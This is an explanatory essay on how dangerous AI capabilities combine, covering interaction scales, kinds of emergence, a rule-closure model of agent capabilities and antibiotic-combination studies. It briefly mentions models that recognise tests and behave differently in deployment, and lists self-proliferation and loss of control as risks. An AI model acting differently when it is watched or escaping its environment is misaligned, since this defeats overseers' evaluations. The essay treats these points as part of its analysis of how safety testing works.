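# Combined AI capabilities: effects that do not add up and effects that cannot be predicted

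## What are the two claims about combined capabilities?

Before releasing an AI system, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, helping to make a weapon or manipulating people. They mostly test for one ability at a time. But a system in use has all its abilities at once, and much of the writing on AI risk holds that abilities which look harmless in separate tests may be dangerous together. This worry rests on two different claims. The first is that the effects of combined capabilities do not add up, so the capabilities together do more or less than the sum of what each does alone. The second is that nobody can infer what the combination will do from knowledge of the individual capabilities. The two claims are easy to confuse, and the second contains several distinct claims.

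### What a capability is, and how developers test for one

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because further training, a better-worded request or access to tools can substantially change what a system can do, as the report's first edition (2025) warned. An unfamiliar setting can also make the system perform worse.

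*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on moving abilities from one model to another, gives a more exact definition. Take a model $\mathcal{M}$, a range of questions $q$, a range of ways $p$ to word the request, and a score $m$ for the behaviour of interest. The model has the capability if its average score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\left[m(\mathcal{M};q,p)\right],$$

stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. One right answer is therefore not a capability. Nor does one wrong answer rule a capability out, since the question may have been ambiguous or the marking program may have misread the reply, two false alarms that *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists. For present purposes a capability is something an AI system can reliably do, alone or with given tools, and that a test can measure.

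*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of nine capabilities to test for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether somebody is testing it) and self-proliferation (escaping its environment and spreading). Tests tend to measure one of these capabilities at a time. For example, Google DeepMind's game "Make-me-say", in which a language model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word, measures little besides manipulation.

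Company safety policies have much the same layout. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets separate danger thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' policies and finds that most contain similar thresholds. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the company's first "Critical" rating, which was for cybersecurity alone. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a common testing scheme, arguing that existing tests belong to one vendor, cover one capability, or yield separate numbers that nobody can merge into a single profile.

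A separate test covers one capability, or a few, while a whole-system test covers the full combination in realistic conditions. Passing a separate test shows that a system can do something, but failing one is much weaker evidence that it can't. In an example from *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common class of programming error, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then put the same model inside a new scaffold, software that supplies a model with tools and a way of working, and the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. A model plus a scaffold is already a combination, and the model's original score was a very poor guide to how that combination would perform.

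### The 2023 statement

*An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Google DeepMind's 2023 post announcing the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, made an early claim about combined capabilities: "The most high-risk cases will involve multiple dangerous capabilities combined together."

An attack on a well-defended network takes skill at finding flaws, writing code to exploit them, avoiding detection and changing the plan when something goes wrong. A system that lacks one of these skills may make no progress. Shevlane and colleagues group most of them under the single heading of cyber-offence, so what counts as one capability depends partly on how the tester divides them. Bengio and colleagues reason similarly about loss of control, their term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A system would need to use several capabilities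 in combination and in sequence, over long periods and in the real world.

The system does not need every capability itself, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can fill a gap. The combination that matters may therefore include more than the model being tested. Some dangers also require few capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that several moderate abilities may be enough in a suitable workflow, and that one narrow ability can have large consequences if it works through a powerful interface.

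The 2023 statement is only about how many capabilities the worst cases involve. It leaves open whether their effects add up and whether anyone could predict the result. The accompanying advice was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses the model or that it acts against its makers' intentions. This advice leans towards prediction, because judging whether a profile is enough requires some idea of how the capabilities combine. Shevlane and colleagues knew that their understanding of this was incomplete, and called for research into which combinations would be most dangerous.

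Google now defines its critical thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities that a model must have to cause severe harm along the "main foreseeable paths", and it considers the risk from a model that reaches none of these thresholds acceptable. Under this definition, a model that lacks one of the required capabilities does not reach the threshold, however strong its other capabilities are. The approach can therefore handle effects that do not add up, but it can miss a path to harm that nobody foresaw.

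### A key and a lock

Someone needs both a locked box and its key to get the jewellery inside. If getting the jewellery scores 1 and failing to get it scores 0, the key alone scores 0, the box alone scores 0, and the two together score 1. The effects do not add, because the separate effects sum to 0 + 0 = 0. An interaction is the amount by which a combined effect differs from what the separate effects would give under a stated rule. Here the rule is addition, and the interaction is 1.

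Yet a locksmith can tell from the cuts in the key and the pins in the lock whether the key will turn, without trying it. The locksmith has a composition rule, which is a rule for working out how a whole behaves from facts about its parts and their arrangement. So the claim about adding is true for the key and the box, but the claim about inference is not.

AI research has cases with the same structure. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two software agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining their capabilities, even if neither can reach it alone. Given the rules that link the capabilities, a short algorithm computes exactly when this happens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a more everyday example, in which some combinations of safe questions to a model are unsafe. Whether a given developer could have foreseen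 a particular combination is a separate question, and depends on what the developer knew.

Effects can also add up without being predictable. Suppose one drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, a second lowers it by 5, and both together lower it by exactly 15. A doctor who had never seen the drugs used together, and did not know how either of them works, would have had no good reason to expect 15, because drugs can interfere with each other.

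### Five claims

To say that nobody can infer the whole from the parts leaves open who is doing the inferring, from what knowledge of the parts, and by what method. Different answers give different claims. Together with the claim about adding there are five worth keeping apart:

1. The effects do not add. This is the key and the box. It is a claim about the size of effects on some scale, and foresight does not enter into it.
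2. The tester does not know the composition rule. Someone clearing out a relative's house finds a key and a locked box, and cannot tell whether they belong together. The locksmith could. The gap is in the tester's knowledge, and study may close it. The outcome may be unpredicted, in that nobody in fact foresaw it, without being unpredictable, which would mean that the evidence available beforehand could not have revealed it.
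3. The parts behave differently in the whole than in any smaller test. A child plays quietly alone, and quietly with either of two friends, and runs wild when both friends visit. No record of the child alone, or of any pair, would have shown this. The child is a context-dependent part. An AI system could be one too: Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, and a model that can do so might behave one way in every small test and another way in deployment.
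4. The only way to find the outcome is to run the whole. In the children's card game War the players make no choices. If they pick up their winnings in a fixed order, the deal settles every turn. A spectator who knows the order of both packs has all the facts, and still, as far as anyone knows, has to play the game through to learn who wins. This is weak emergence in the philosopher Mark Bedau's sense.
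5. The outcome does not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts as they behave in the whole. It would take new basic laws or powers to account for it. Philosophers call this strong emergence, and there is no everyday example that they all accept.

These claims do not form a series in which each includes the one before it. The cards in War are not context-dependent, since a queen beats a ten in every deal, yet somebody still has to play the game out. The spectator knows the composition rule completely, so the need to run the whole game does not come from ignorance of the rule. The child is context-dependent, but once the parents have seen all three children together, they can predict next Saturday from a one-line rule, without a simulation. Weak and strong emergence exclude each other, because simulating the parts yields a weakly emergent outcome but could not yield a strongly emergent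 one. A strongly emergent outcome might even be easy to predict the second time, if the new law were simple and someone had already seen it at work.

The reason a combined effect is hard to predict determines what a tester can do about it. If the rule for how capabilities combine is unknown, research may find it, perhaps without any test of the whole system. If the parts behave differently in different contexts, larger combinations need testing, up to the full system if necessary. If running the system is the only way to learn the result, a developer can still try to run it in isolation before release. Strong emergence is the only case in which complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough to predict the whole, and it is far from clear that the argument for catastrophic risk requires it.

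### Three uses of "emergent"

Much of the confusion between these claims comes from the word "emergent", which writers on AI apply to capabilities in at least three senses. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) help distinguish these senses.

The most common sense of "emergent" is a sudden gain with scale. A 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed it. In three-digit addition, a standard example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers still dispute how abrupt such jumps are, since some become gradual under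 a finer-grained score. Either way, the experiment tests a single skill across models of different sizes and does not measure two skills separately and then together.

In a looser sense, an emergent ability is one that nobody trained for. Researchers have applied the word to numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning in models whose basic training was to predict the next word of a text. Berti and colleagues find that some researchers use it for everything a model picks up implicitly during training. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted at least four meanings in the research literature, two of them opposites: a property the model shows without explicit training for it, and a property it learned from its training data. They add that showing an ability arose without relevant training examples requires searching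 the training data, which outsiders cannot do for many commercial models. In this sense, "emergent" describes what the developers intended or expected, so it supports at most the claim that an ability was unpredicted.

The third sense is the old one from physics and the study of complex systems: a property of a whole that its parts lack. A tankful of molecules has fluid pressure, for example, though a single molecule has none. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for roughly this sort of case, in which a system reorganises so that a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict it. On this view emergence makes prediction easier, as when an engineer forecasts how water will flow through a pipe without tracking any molecules. Emergence also need not be sudden. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program that works only once its last piece is in place will show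 an abrupt gain in performance, but that this does not make the gain emergent.

The closest claim to this sense in AI research is that a model has built an internal representation of its subject. Researchers trained a network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues call such evidence provocative but incomplete, because a later study described the apparent representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

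Even careful documents can blend the senses of "emergent." The glossary in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues uses the word for capabilities that nobody expected to appear in training and that would be hard to forecast even with exact knowledge of the training setup. This definition combines what people expected with what they could have worked out. Spera uses "emergent" for a capability that follows mechanically from known rules. A reader who sees the word in both places could easily take the result on three-digit addition as evidence that two harmless skills will combine in ways nobody can foresee, but that result concerns one skill in increasingly large models.

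## What does it mean for two effects not to add up?

Statisticians have an exact version of the claim that effects do not add. Suppose a tester can run a system with capability A, with capability B, with both, and with neither. Write $f$ for the score in each case. The interaction is then

$$I = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither}).$$

The last term corrects for double counting. A system may score above zero with neither capability, and the scores for A and B both include that starting level. In the key and box example, the starting level was zero, so the term made no difference. Walter and Belo (2023) use the same formula in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* for trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither.

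Suppose a system trying to break into a test network succeeds 1% of the time with neither capability A nor B, 5% with only A, 5% with only B, and 25% with both. Each capability alone adds 4 percentage points, so if the effects added up, the system with both would succeed 1 + 4 + 4 = 9% of the time. The interaction is the difference between the actual rate and this sum, which is 25 − 5 − 5 + 1 = 16 points.

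The 16 points are also the difference between two effects of A. A raises the success rate by 4 points without B and by 20 points with B, so "the effect of A" is ambiguous. A tester might report 4, or might average the two cases and report 12. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that moving the reference point in this way changes the single effects but not the interaction, which is 16 points here either way.

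### A different scale gives a different answer

The same four numbers also fit a simpler description, in which each capability multiplies the success rate by five. Two fivefold increases turn 1% into 25%, which is the rate the system achieves, so there is no interaction under this description. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the formula gives log 25 − log 5 − log 5 + log 1 = 0.

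Medical statisticians often use a third scale, the odds, which is the ratio of successes to failures. Each capability alone multiplies the odds by about 5.2. Multiplying by 5.2 twice would give a success rate of about 21.5%, so there is still a small positive interaction on this scale.

| Rule for combining the effects | Success rate it gives for both | Interaction, given an actual rate of 25% |
|---|---|---|
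| Add percentage points | 9% | Large and positive |
| Multiply the odds | 21.5% | Small and positive |
| Multiply the rates | 25% | None |

This is not a quirk of the numbers. Suppose two effects both added and multiplied exactly. Writing $f_0$ for the score with neither capability, that would require

$$f(A) + f(B) - f_0 = \frac{f(A)\,f(B)}{f_0}, \quad\text{or}\quad \bigl(f(A)-f_0\bigr)\bigl(f(B)-f_0\bigr) = 0,$$

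which is true only if A or B does nothing on its own. So whenever both capabilities have some effect, they interact on at least one of the two scales, a rule that *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives for causes of disease. Someone who reports that two capabilities interact, and doesn't name the scale, has reported very little.

Changing the scale can even reverse the sign of the interaction. Suppose the chances of success per attempt stay the same, but the attacker can make 100 independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. The chance of at least one success is then about 63% with neither capability, 99.4% with either alone, and almost exactly 100% with both, so the interaction is about −35 percentage points. The two capabilities reinforce each other when the attacker has a single attempt, but with 100 attempts either one makes the other nearly redundant.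 The sign changes between 16 and 17 attempts.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a case where the choice of scale affected policy. Compared with people who neither currently smoked nor had worked with asbestos, the risk of lung cancer was 10.2 times as high for people exposed to asbestos, 21.7 times as high for smokers, and 43.1 times as high for people with both exposures. Adding the two increases in risk to the baseline of 1 gives 30.9, and multiplying the two ratios gives 221.3. The observed 43.1 was far below the product and statistically indistinguishable from the sum.

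The researchers who collected the data wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. If the effects add, smoking causes about the same number of extra cancers per thousand people among asbestos workers as among other people, and there is no particular reason to single out the asbestos workers. That conclusion goes a little beyond the data, because the 95% confidence interval around 43.1 ran from 20.1 to 88.6, so the combined effect could be considerably larger than the sum. But an additive scale seems right, because the aim was to count people who fall ill.

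The same reasoning favours plain probabilities when the worry is about how many attacks succeed. Over 1,000 single attempts, an interaction of 16 percentage points means 160 more successful break-ins than addition would give, and switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change that number. How the two capabilities work together inside the system is a separate question. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of guidelines for medical researchers, warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative pattern points to a particular biological mechanism, and there is no obvious reason why software should be different.

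### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to measure memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger under one condition than under another. This interaction does not by itself show that people forget faster under that condition, because the experiment measures the probability of a correct answer rather than the quality of the information in memory. Loftus drew four curves that might connect the two, and on every curve better information meant more correct answers. Two of the curves preserved the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it, so any conclusion about forgetting depended on a curve that nobody had measured. Benchmark scores are related to the skills behind them in a similar way, which is why researchers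 dispute sudden jumps in AI ability.

A change of scale is monotone if it keeps all scores in the same order. An interaction is removable if some monotone change of scale makes the effects add up. With two capabilities, each either present or absent, the interaction is always removable if each capability helps both with and without the other. Taking logarithms removes the 16-point interaction in the break-in example.

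A crossover interaction is different. Suppose a model has to finish a task before a deadline. It succeeds 20% of the time with neither capability, 40% if it can make detailed plans, and 50% if it can use a set of tools. With both, it spends so long planning that it often runs out of time to use the tools, and succeeds 30% of the time. Planning helps without the tools and hurts with them. Let $g$ be any monotone change of scale. For the effects to add on the new scale, planning would have to make the same difference in both cases:

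$$g(40) - g(20) = g(30) - g(50).$$

The left side is positive and the right side is negative, whatever $g$ is. No rescaling can get rid of the interaction.

Berrington de González and Cox found a real case of reversal in a large British study of women's health. Among women of normal weight, those who had taken one type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the usual risk of cancer of the womb lining. Among obese women, those who had taken it had only 0.67 times the usual risk. They describe such reversals as relatively rare but usually of considerable interest. They also warn against treating only reversals as genuine interactions, because researchers would then overlook large and important effects that are removable.

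The key and the box are a borderline case. Their scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and no monotone change of scale can make them additive, because the key alone makes no difference and any rescaling leaves that difference at zero. This holds only if the zeros are exact. If the scores were 0.01%, 1%, 1% and 100%, multiplication would fit them perfectly. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls such cases "borderline nonremovable" and advises caution, since an experiment rarely has the power to tell no effect from a small one. A system with a true success rate of 1% will fail all of 100 attempts about 37% of the time, so seeing no successes from either capability alone is poor evidence that each is useless alone.

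Few researchers keep these distinctions in mind. When Wagenmakers and colleagues went through a year of articles in the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant two-by-two interactions and classified only four as crossovers. They also showed 100 psychology students and academics a graph of a removable interaction and a conclusion about memory drawn from it, and four people spotted the problem. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) later argued in *Buy three but get only two* that the problem extends to single effects, and that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable.

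Colleagues often asked Wagenmakers and his co-authors why anyone would want to transform a scale. They answer that nobody has to, provided the conclusion is only about the measured score. The difficulty starts when a researcher uses the score to draw a conclusion about something underlying it.

Capabilities also come in degrees, and this makes some interactions harder to remove. Loftus gives an example with three levels of each factor. Read as success rates for a weak, medium or strong version of two capabilities, his numbers are:

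| | Weak B | Medium B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak A** | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| **Medium A** | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| **Strong A** | 50% | 70% | 90% |

More of either capability always helps, so the effects never cross over, but no monotone change of scale makes them add. If one did, each level of A and each level of B would make a fixed contribution on the new scale. Strong A with medium B (70%) beats medium A with strong B (65%), and medium A with weak B (45%) beats weak A with medium B (35%). Adding these two comparisons cancels the medium levels, so strong A with weak B would have to beat weak A with strong B. The table shows the opposite, 50% against 55%. If the 55% were 40%, there would be no contradiction and a suitable rescaling would exist.

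### From two capabilities to ten

With $k$ capabilities, each present or absent, there are $2^k$ combinations. Ten capabilities give 1,024. The interaction formula extends to all of them by splitting each score into terms:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} c_T.$$

Here $S$ is the set of capabilities present, and the sum runs over every smaller set $T$ inside it, including the empty set and $S$ itself. The term $c_T$ is the contribution that appears only when all the members of $T$ are there together. For two capabilities, the pair term $c_{AB}$ is just $I$. For three, the triple term is what remains after the starting level, the single effects and the pairs have had their say:

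$$c_{ABC} = f(ABC) - f(AB) - f(AC) - f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) - f(\text{none}).$$

The order of a term is the number of capabilities in it. Ten capabilities have one starting level, 10 single terms, 45 pairs, 120 triples and 848 terms of higher order, which makes 1,024 in all.

The full expansion has exactly as many terms as there are combinations, so it can fit any data, even a table of 1,024 random numbers. A tester can work upwards from the smallest sets. The score with no capabilities gives the starting level, each score with one capability gives the term for that capability, and each score with two gives the term for that pair. Each further score adds one new term, equal to whatever part of the score the earlier terms leave unexplained. The full expansion therefore predicts nothing. A tester who has measured 1,023 of the combinations, all except the one with all ten capabilities, still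 cannot work out the last score, because it contains a tenth-order term that appears nowhere else.

To make a prediction, the tester has to assume something about the terms nobody has measured, usually that the higher-order ones are small. If all terms beyond pairs were zero, 56 measurements would be enough to predict the other 968 combinations. The assumption has to be tested by experiment, which is difficult. Walter and Belo note that clinical trials are often too small to detect an interaction even between two treatments. Errors also accumulate with order. A tenth-order term combines 1,024 separate scores, so if each score had an independent error of 2 points, the term would have an error of 64.

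Large higher-order terms don't prevent prediction if they follow a pattern. Suppose a system succeeds 0.1% of the time with no capabilities, and each of three capabilities multiplies the rate by five, so that it reaches 12.5% with all three. In percentage points, each single term is 0.4, each pair term is 1.6 and the triple term is 6.4. The triple term accounts for more than half of the final score, and a tester who left it out would predict 6.1%. A tester who saw that each capability alone multiplied the rate by five, and assumed that the combined effects would multiply too, would predict exactly 12.5%. On a logarithmic scale, the pair and triple terms are all zero, so the apparent order of an interaction, like its size, can depend on the scale.

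The expansion is useless for a task that needs all ten capabilities and gives no partial credit. Every term except the last is zero, and every test of nine or fewer capabilities scores zero. Someone who knew what the task required could still have predicted the result without running any tests.

### What a mere aggregate would be

If failing to add up is so common, it helps to ask what a property would be like if the whole really were nothing more than its parts put together. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt calls such a property aggregative. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, sets four conditions:

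1. Swapping parts, or replacing them with equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its kind.
3. Taking the whole apart and putting it back together in another way leaves the property unchanged.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

The weight of a pile of stones is the obvious example of a property that adds up. The total stays the same if you shuffle the stones, or split the pile in two and recombine it. Very few other properties are as unaffected by such changes. Wimsatt assessed some of them as follows.

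| Property | Swapping | Adding or removing | Reassembling | No help or hindrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volume | In some cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critical mass of nuclear fuel | In some cases | No | Yes | No |
| Stability of a rock pile | Only for identical rocks | No | No | No |
| Gain of ideal amplifiers in a row | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even volume does not always add up, since salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Wimsatt counts little as additive beyond mass and a few conserved quantities, such as momentum and net electric charge.

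If one amplifier doubles a signal and the next triples it, together they multiply it by six, so their effects do not add. Wimsatt still counts them as an aggregate because engineers measure gain in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which the effects do add. An aggregate therefore need not be a sum, and the appropriate operation depends on the property and on the purpose of the inquiry. The amplifiers also count as an aggregate only if they are ideal and connected in a row. Real ones miss very faint signals and run out of power on strong ones, so their order matters, and wiring some of them side by side also changes the total. Wimsatt thinks most apparent aggregates look simple because someone has held the arrangement of their parts fixed without saying so.

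Whether a property meets the conditions can also depend on how the investigator divides the whole into parts. The interactions a tester finds will therefore depend on whether the tester treats cyber-offence as one capability or several.

Wimsatt then defines emergence very broadly, as the failure of one or more of the four conditions. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, objects that interaction among the parts cannot be enough for emergence, since the stones in a pile attract one another by gravity and their total mass is still a plain aggregate. Wimsatt could reply that his fourth condition concerns only interactions that affect the property in question, and gravity between the stones does not noticeably affect their mass. But he would not consider the word "emergence" very important anyway. On his account, emergence is common and fully compatible with explaining the whole by its parts.

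His example is an electronic oscillator. If you connect a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way, the current swings back and forth at a steady rate. None of the components does this alone, yet an engineer can calculate the frequency in advance from measurements of the separate components and a diagram of how they connect. The ecologist Richard Levins, whose classification Wimsatt takes up, called this a composed system, meaning that the arrangement matters but an engineer can learn everything the calculation requires about each part by studying it in isolation. Levins contrasted composed systems with evolved systems, such as organisms, whose parts developed together and may not be clearly separable. A trained AI model may well be closer to an organism than to an oscillator, because its abilities all took shape in the same network. But the fact that its capabilities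 don't add up is not evidence of this, because the oscillator's behavior isn't the sum of its components' behavior either.

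## Can a combination be predicted when its effects do not add?

Such a combination can be predicted if somebody knows the composition rule, as a locksmith does with a key and an engineer does with an oscillator. AI systems do not come with such a rule, so the practical question is where to get one. This section starts with a model of AI capabilities that has every rule written into it. It then turns to biology, a harder case in which researchers had to learn the rules from experiments and could check their predictions against combinations they had not yet tried.

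### When every rule is known

Spera represents each capability as a point. A capability may be something a language model does, a software tool, or a service that a person provides. Rules connect the points. Each rule has a set of inputs and an output, and it fires only when the system has every input. The closure of a starting set $A$, $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything the system can reach by firing rules until nothing new appears. Some points are forbidden, and a system is safe if its closure contains none of them.

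Three points are enough to show that two safe agents can be unsafe together. Call them $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden, and let there be a single rule:

$$\{u_1, u_2\} \to f.$$

To compute a closure, the algorithm keeps a count of the inputs each rule is still missing. It takes the system's capabilities from a queue one at a time and subtracts one from the count of every rule that needs that capability. When a rule's count reaches zero, the algorithm adds the rule's output to the queue. In this example, the only rule needs two inputs, so its count starts at 2.

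| Starting set | Counter at the end | Closure | Reaches $f$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | $u_1$ | No |
| $u_2$ | 1 | $u_2$ | No |
| $u_1$ and $u_2$ | 0 | $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$ | Yes |

As with the key and the box, the combined effect comes entirely from interaction. It can still be predicted perfectly without running the two agents together.

The algorithm also takes little computation, because it handles each capability once and each input of each rule once. With 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of up to three inputs, it takes at most about 31,000 steps, although there are $2^{1000}$ possible combinations of capabilities.

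Spera's larger example is a travel agent with twelve capabilities and eight rules. An agent that starts with only the ability to interpret a customer's request reaches four capabilities: that one, searching for flights, searching for hotels and checking visa requirements. An agent that starts with only the ability to look up the customer's profile gains no others. Together they reach all twelve in five rounds, ending with a discounted package that requires a booked flight, a booked hotel and an insurance quote. The total of twelve cannot be predicted from the separate counts of four and one, but anyone with the list of rules can work it out on paper.

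Spera concludes that no check of separate components can guarantee the safety of the whole, however well designed the components are. This is true of checks that ignore the rules, and Spera acknowledges that security engineers have long known of attacks that combine harmless permissions. But the whole is still predictable, since the same paper contains an algorithm that predicts it.

One of the paper's other theorems would have been very useful to testers if it were true. It states that the number of points a system gains from new capabilities shows diminishing returns (in technical terms, that the gain is submodular). The gain from adding two capabilities together could then never exceed the sum of the gains from adding each alone, so separate tests would put a ceiling on the combination. The three-point example refutes it. Starting from nothing,

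$$|\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})| + |\mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})| = 1 + 1 = 2,$$
$$|\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\})| = 3.$$

Knowing the rules also doesn't make it easy to list every dangerous combination. Suppose a forbidden result takes ten steps, and each step can be done with either of two capabilities. Then $2^{10}$ = 1,024 different sets of ten capabilities are each just enough to produce the result. Checking one set is quick, but each added step doubles the number of sets, so a complete list soon becomes unmanageable.

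### Who has the list?

The algorithm can predict only what follows from its list of rules. If the designer of the three-point system had left out its one rule, the algorithm would have passed the pair as safe. A log of past use reveals a rule only if some system has already had all of that rule's inputs at once. Spera leaves open how many records it would take to learn the rules reliably.

Spera estimated how common joint requirements are using 900 records of AI agents carrying out tasks with several tools. The records came from two public benchmarks, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench. A program flagged a record if some result needed two or more capabilities together and no chain of single-input rules could produce it. It flagged 383 records, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

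The figure describes how often ordinary tasks have joint requirements, not how often combinations are dangerous. Both benchmarks consist of tasks that use several tools, so the rate in everyday use may be quite different. Two people labelled a tenth of the records by hand, and their agreement on ToolBench was good (0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but the program could still systematically overcount or undercount. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks, one of which has formally stated preconditions to check against.

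The source of the data is also unclear. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), gives the same 42.6% with the same confidence interval, but describes the records as sessions from a telecoms company's system with twelve capabilities. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the figure is best taken as a sign that joint requirements are not rare.

The follow-up paper's main result is that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases with if-then rules. The three-point example becomes a single rule: if the system has $u_1$ and $u_2$, then it has $f$. Database researchers have studied such rules for decades, and their methods apply to the model. For example, when someone adds a tool, a program can update only the conclusions that depend on it. A conclusion's derivation also shows which capabilities led to it. In Spera's telecoms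 example, a billing agent and a payment agent are each safe, but together they reach a state that violates the security standard for card payments. The program traces the violation to one capability from each agent.

The equivalence also shows what the model leaves out. In the model, an extra capability can open new paths but never close one, so it cannot represent the planner that ran out of time to use its tools, or a monitor that makes a system safer. Spera also excludes capabilities whose meaning depends on context, which rules out cases like the child who runs wild only when both friends visit. The model shows that effects that do not add up can still be predicted perfectly, but this relies on the assumption that every part behaves the same in every context.

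### Antibiotics: from pairs to ten drugs

Biologists seldom have a list of rules, but they can guess the general form of a rule, fit it to small combinations, and test it on large ones. Antibiotics suit this approach well because a laboratory can mix them in any combination and measure how fast the bacteria grow.

Let $g_A$ be the growth rate with drug A, as a fraction of growth without drugs. If the drugs acted independently, their fractions would multiply. In *Mechanism-Independent Method for Predicting Response to Multidrug Combinations in Bacteria*, Wood, Nishida and colleagues (2012) reported that, for a wide range of drugs, responses to pairs are enough to infer the effects of larger mixtures in two species, *E. coli* and *S. aureus*. For three drugs, the formula starts from the independent prediction $g_A g_B g_C$ and corrects it for the amount by which each pair departs from independence.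 After simplification,

$$g_{ABC} = g_A g_{BC} + g_B g_{AC} + g_C g_{AB} - 2\,g_A g_B g_C.$$

Suppose each drug alone leaves growth at 80%. If the drugs acted independently, any pair would leave 64% and all three would leave 51%. If every pair is instead measured at 70%, the formula gives 3 × 0.8 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.512, or about 66%, for all three. That is far from the 51% expected of independent drugs, but the pair measurements are enough to predict it if the three drugs together have no additional interaction.

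Tekin, White and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, examined how often something new happens. They used eight antibiotics, each at three low concentrations chosen so that the drug alone would slow growth by roughly 1%, 5% or 10%. They then measured 251 pairs, 1,512 trios, 5,670 sets of four and 13,608 sets of five. They define an emergent three-way interaction as the measured growth minus the value from the formula above, so their study is in effect a large test of that formula. For sets of four and five, they subtracted the growth expected from all the smaller sets.

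Emergent interactions were common, and became more common as the number of drugs increased, so results for pairs are often not enough to predict the effect of a larger combination. With five drugs, even complete results for every set of up to four often did not fully predict the effect of all five.

But the count shows how often the formula missed by more than a cutoff, and Tekin and colleagues rescaled each miss before applying the cutoff. It does not show how large the errors in growth were. A different formula might also miss less often. Katzir, Cokol and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*, tested one that works on doses. The idea is that one drug can make another act as though the dose were lower or higher than it is:

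$$D_1^{\text{eff}} = \frac{D_1}{1 + a_{12}\,\dfrac{x_2}{1 + x_2}}.$$

Here $D_1$ is the true dose of drug 1, and $x_2$ is the effective dose of drug 2 divided by the dose at which drug 2 alone halves growth. The number $a_{12}$ describes how strongly drug 2 affects drug 1. If $a_{12} = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, drug 1 acts as if its dose were two-thirds of the true dose. For larger mixtures, the model multiplies each drug's true dose by one such factor for every other drug, then multiplies together the growth fractions at the resulting effective doses.

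Katzir and colleagues measured ten antibiotics and all 45 pairs at 13 dose levels, which gave two interaction numbers per pair, or 90 in all. They used these numbers to predict the effects of larger mixtures, then tested 115 of those mixtures, ranging from trios to all ten drugs. The predictions had an $R^2$ between 0.88 and 0.96, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. Their typical error was 0.077, practically the same as the 0.078 expected from repeating the experiment, and none of the 115 mixtures departed from its prediction by a statistically significant amount. Predictions that assumed the drugs act independently did much worse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 for nine and ten drugs.

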